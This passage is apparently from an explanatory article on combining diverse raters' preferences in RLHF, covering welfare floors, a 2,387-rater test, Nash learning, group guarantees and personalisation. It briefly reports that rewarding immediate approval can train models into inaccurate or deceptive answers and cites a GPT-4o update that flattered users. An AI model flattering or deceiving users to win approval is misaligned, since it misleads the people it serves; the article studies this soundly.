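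If a randomly chosen rater decides, and raters always pick the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by lying. But if their choices also depend on how strongly they feel, they can gain by exaggerating. A member of the majority who chose X every time, instead of 73% of the time, would pull the model further towards X.

### Welfare floors and the test on 2,387 raters

A welfare floor is a minimum b that every person's welfare must reach. The developer maximises average welfare subject to

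θₙ · ψ ≥ b for every person n.

Each person's welfare is a product of two lists of numbers, so this is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve. The solution also maximises a weighted sum of welfare that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the example, a floor of zero raises the minority's total weight from 0.30 to 0.35. The two groups' preferences about caution then cancel out exactly, and the model gives V as often as the floor allows. Average welfare falls by less than 5%.

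Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the methods on Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 200,000 comparisons of language model responses by people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 raters who had made at least 20 comparisons, described each response by 15 features, and estimated how much weight each rater gave each feature. They then calculated each rater's welfare under each method, without training a new language model.

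Some raters had welfare below zero under pooled training, random selection of a rater, and even the method with the highest average welfare. Setting a floor kept everyone at or above the chosen minimum but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this decline came from a few raters whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's. When a random rater decided and choices always followed the estimated preferences, average welfare was 26% below the best average. The loss was 16% in a dataset on kidney allocation and 42% in one on trolley problems, where people disagreed more. In theory the loss has no upper limit, but the extreme conflicts that the proof requires did not appear in these data.

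The floor protects a rater's estimated preferences, and the estimates can be wrong. They correctly predicted 74.5% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The few raters who impose large losses on others are also hard to identify. When the researchers split each person's comparisons into two random halves and estimated these losses from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

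The estimates also implicitly compare how strongly different people hold their preferences. The Bradley-Terry formula measures the strength of a preference by how consistently someone chooses, so a careless rater appears to care less and counts for less in the average. Harsanyi's theorem, which Wojtowicz and colleagues cite in support of weighted sums, does not justify measuring strength this way.

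### Alternatives and objections

Some researchers would rather maximise the reward of the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) describes a small test in which one group of raters wanted cheerful sentences and another wanted short ones, and the trained model satisfied both preferences. Those preferences hardly conflict. When two groups want opposite answers to the same question, this rule gives each answer an equal chance of being chosen, whether the minority is 30% of users or one in a million.

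The rule also requires developers to sort raters into groups, which they can infer from patterns in the ratings if nobody has recorded the groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this step by estimating a range of scores for each answer, instead of one score, and judging the answer by the low end. They trained reward models on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels for which was which. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful responses. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for 25% of these prompts, and the cautious version did so for 13%. The cautious version was two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness. Developers can tell from a wide range that people disagree about an answer, but not who would lose from it.

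Another option is to change the voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives each answer some of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit above, regardless of the original model or how developers select the pairs. But without a penalty, Nash learning would always answer X, because X beats Y in 51.4% of comparisons. Heavily optimised pooled training would do the same. The guarantee also covers only the population's average.

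Personalisation avoids choosing a single answer for everyone. On the first question in the example, giving X to the majority and Y to the minority produces an average welfare of 1.10, compared with 0.40 for always giving Y. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for groups that overlap, such as women and people over 50. The algorithm keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for their groups. It extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group on the list. However, equally precise results for a group that makes up 1% of users require 50 times as many raters overall as for a group that makes up half.

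Brodkey and colleagues tested the new algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six groups and one simulated comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, the best fixed mix of coffees had 1.08 times the welfare that the new algorithm achieved. The ratio was 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. Nash learning raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than random serving did. In a second test, a language model simulated 16 types of people rating six answers to "Why is the sky blue?". The ratios were 1.07 for the new algorithm, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random answers, which did much worse than random serving had in the coffee test, partly because two of the six answers were false.

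A choice among four coffees doesn't represent the range of things people ask a chatbot, and a preference for dark roast affects nobody else. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users illustrates that people can approve of answers that serve them badly. Personalisation also doesn't help with shared decisions, such as which of two patients gets a kidney, because the hospital cannot give both the answer they prefer.

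All of these methods count only the people whose preferences developers collect, so guaranteeing every rater a minimum level of welfare does not protect users who resemble none of the raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors do not represent society's preferences, however carefully developers combine them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting among raters under-represented some social groups.

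### Preferences between answers and effects on lives

This research defines a person's welfare as how well a model's answers match the preferences they express, but those preferences may be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters who contradicted themselves more often tended to rate content as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. Pooling their ratings with everyone else's can therefore make content look safer than consistent raters consider it to be.

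Even people with stable preferences rate an answer before they know its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) describes how rewarding immediate approval can train a model to give inaccurate or deceptive answers, and proposes showing raters a simulation of the consequences first. Models trained this way served users' simulated interests better. But an AI model generates the simulation, so errors in it can carry over into the ratings.

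The test on 2,387 people measures welfare relative to a coin toss between the responses, so a rater with negative welfare may still be better off than without a chatbot. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) compare against how well each person would do alone, which is a more relevant baseline. They study this in theory and in simulations, using assumed utilities.

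None of these studies measures how a chatbot affects people's lives. For the admissions chatbot, researchers could randomly vary whether it mentions Pell Grants and count how many low-income students receive one and enrol in college. If school counsellors already tell these students about the grants, the chatbot's advice may change nothing for them, even if they rate it highly.
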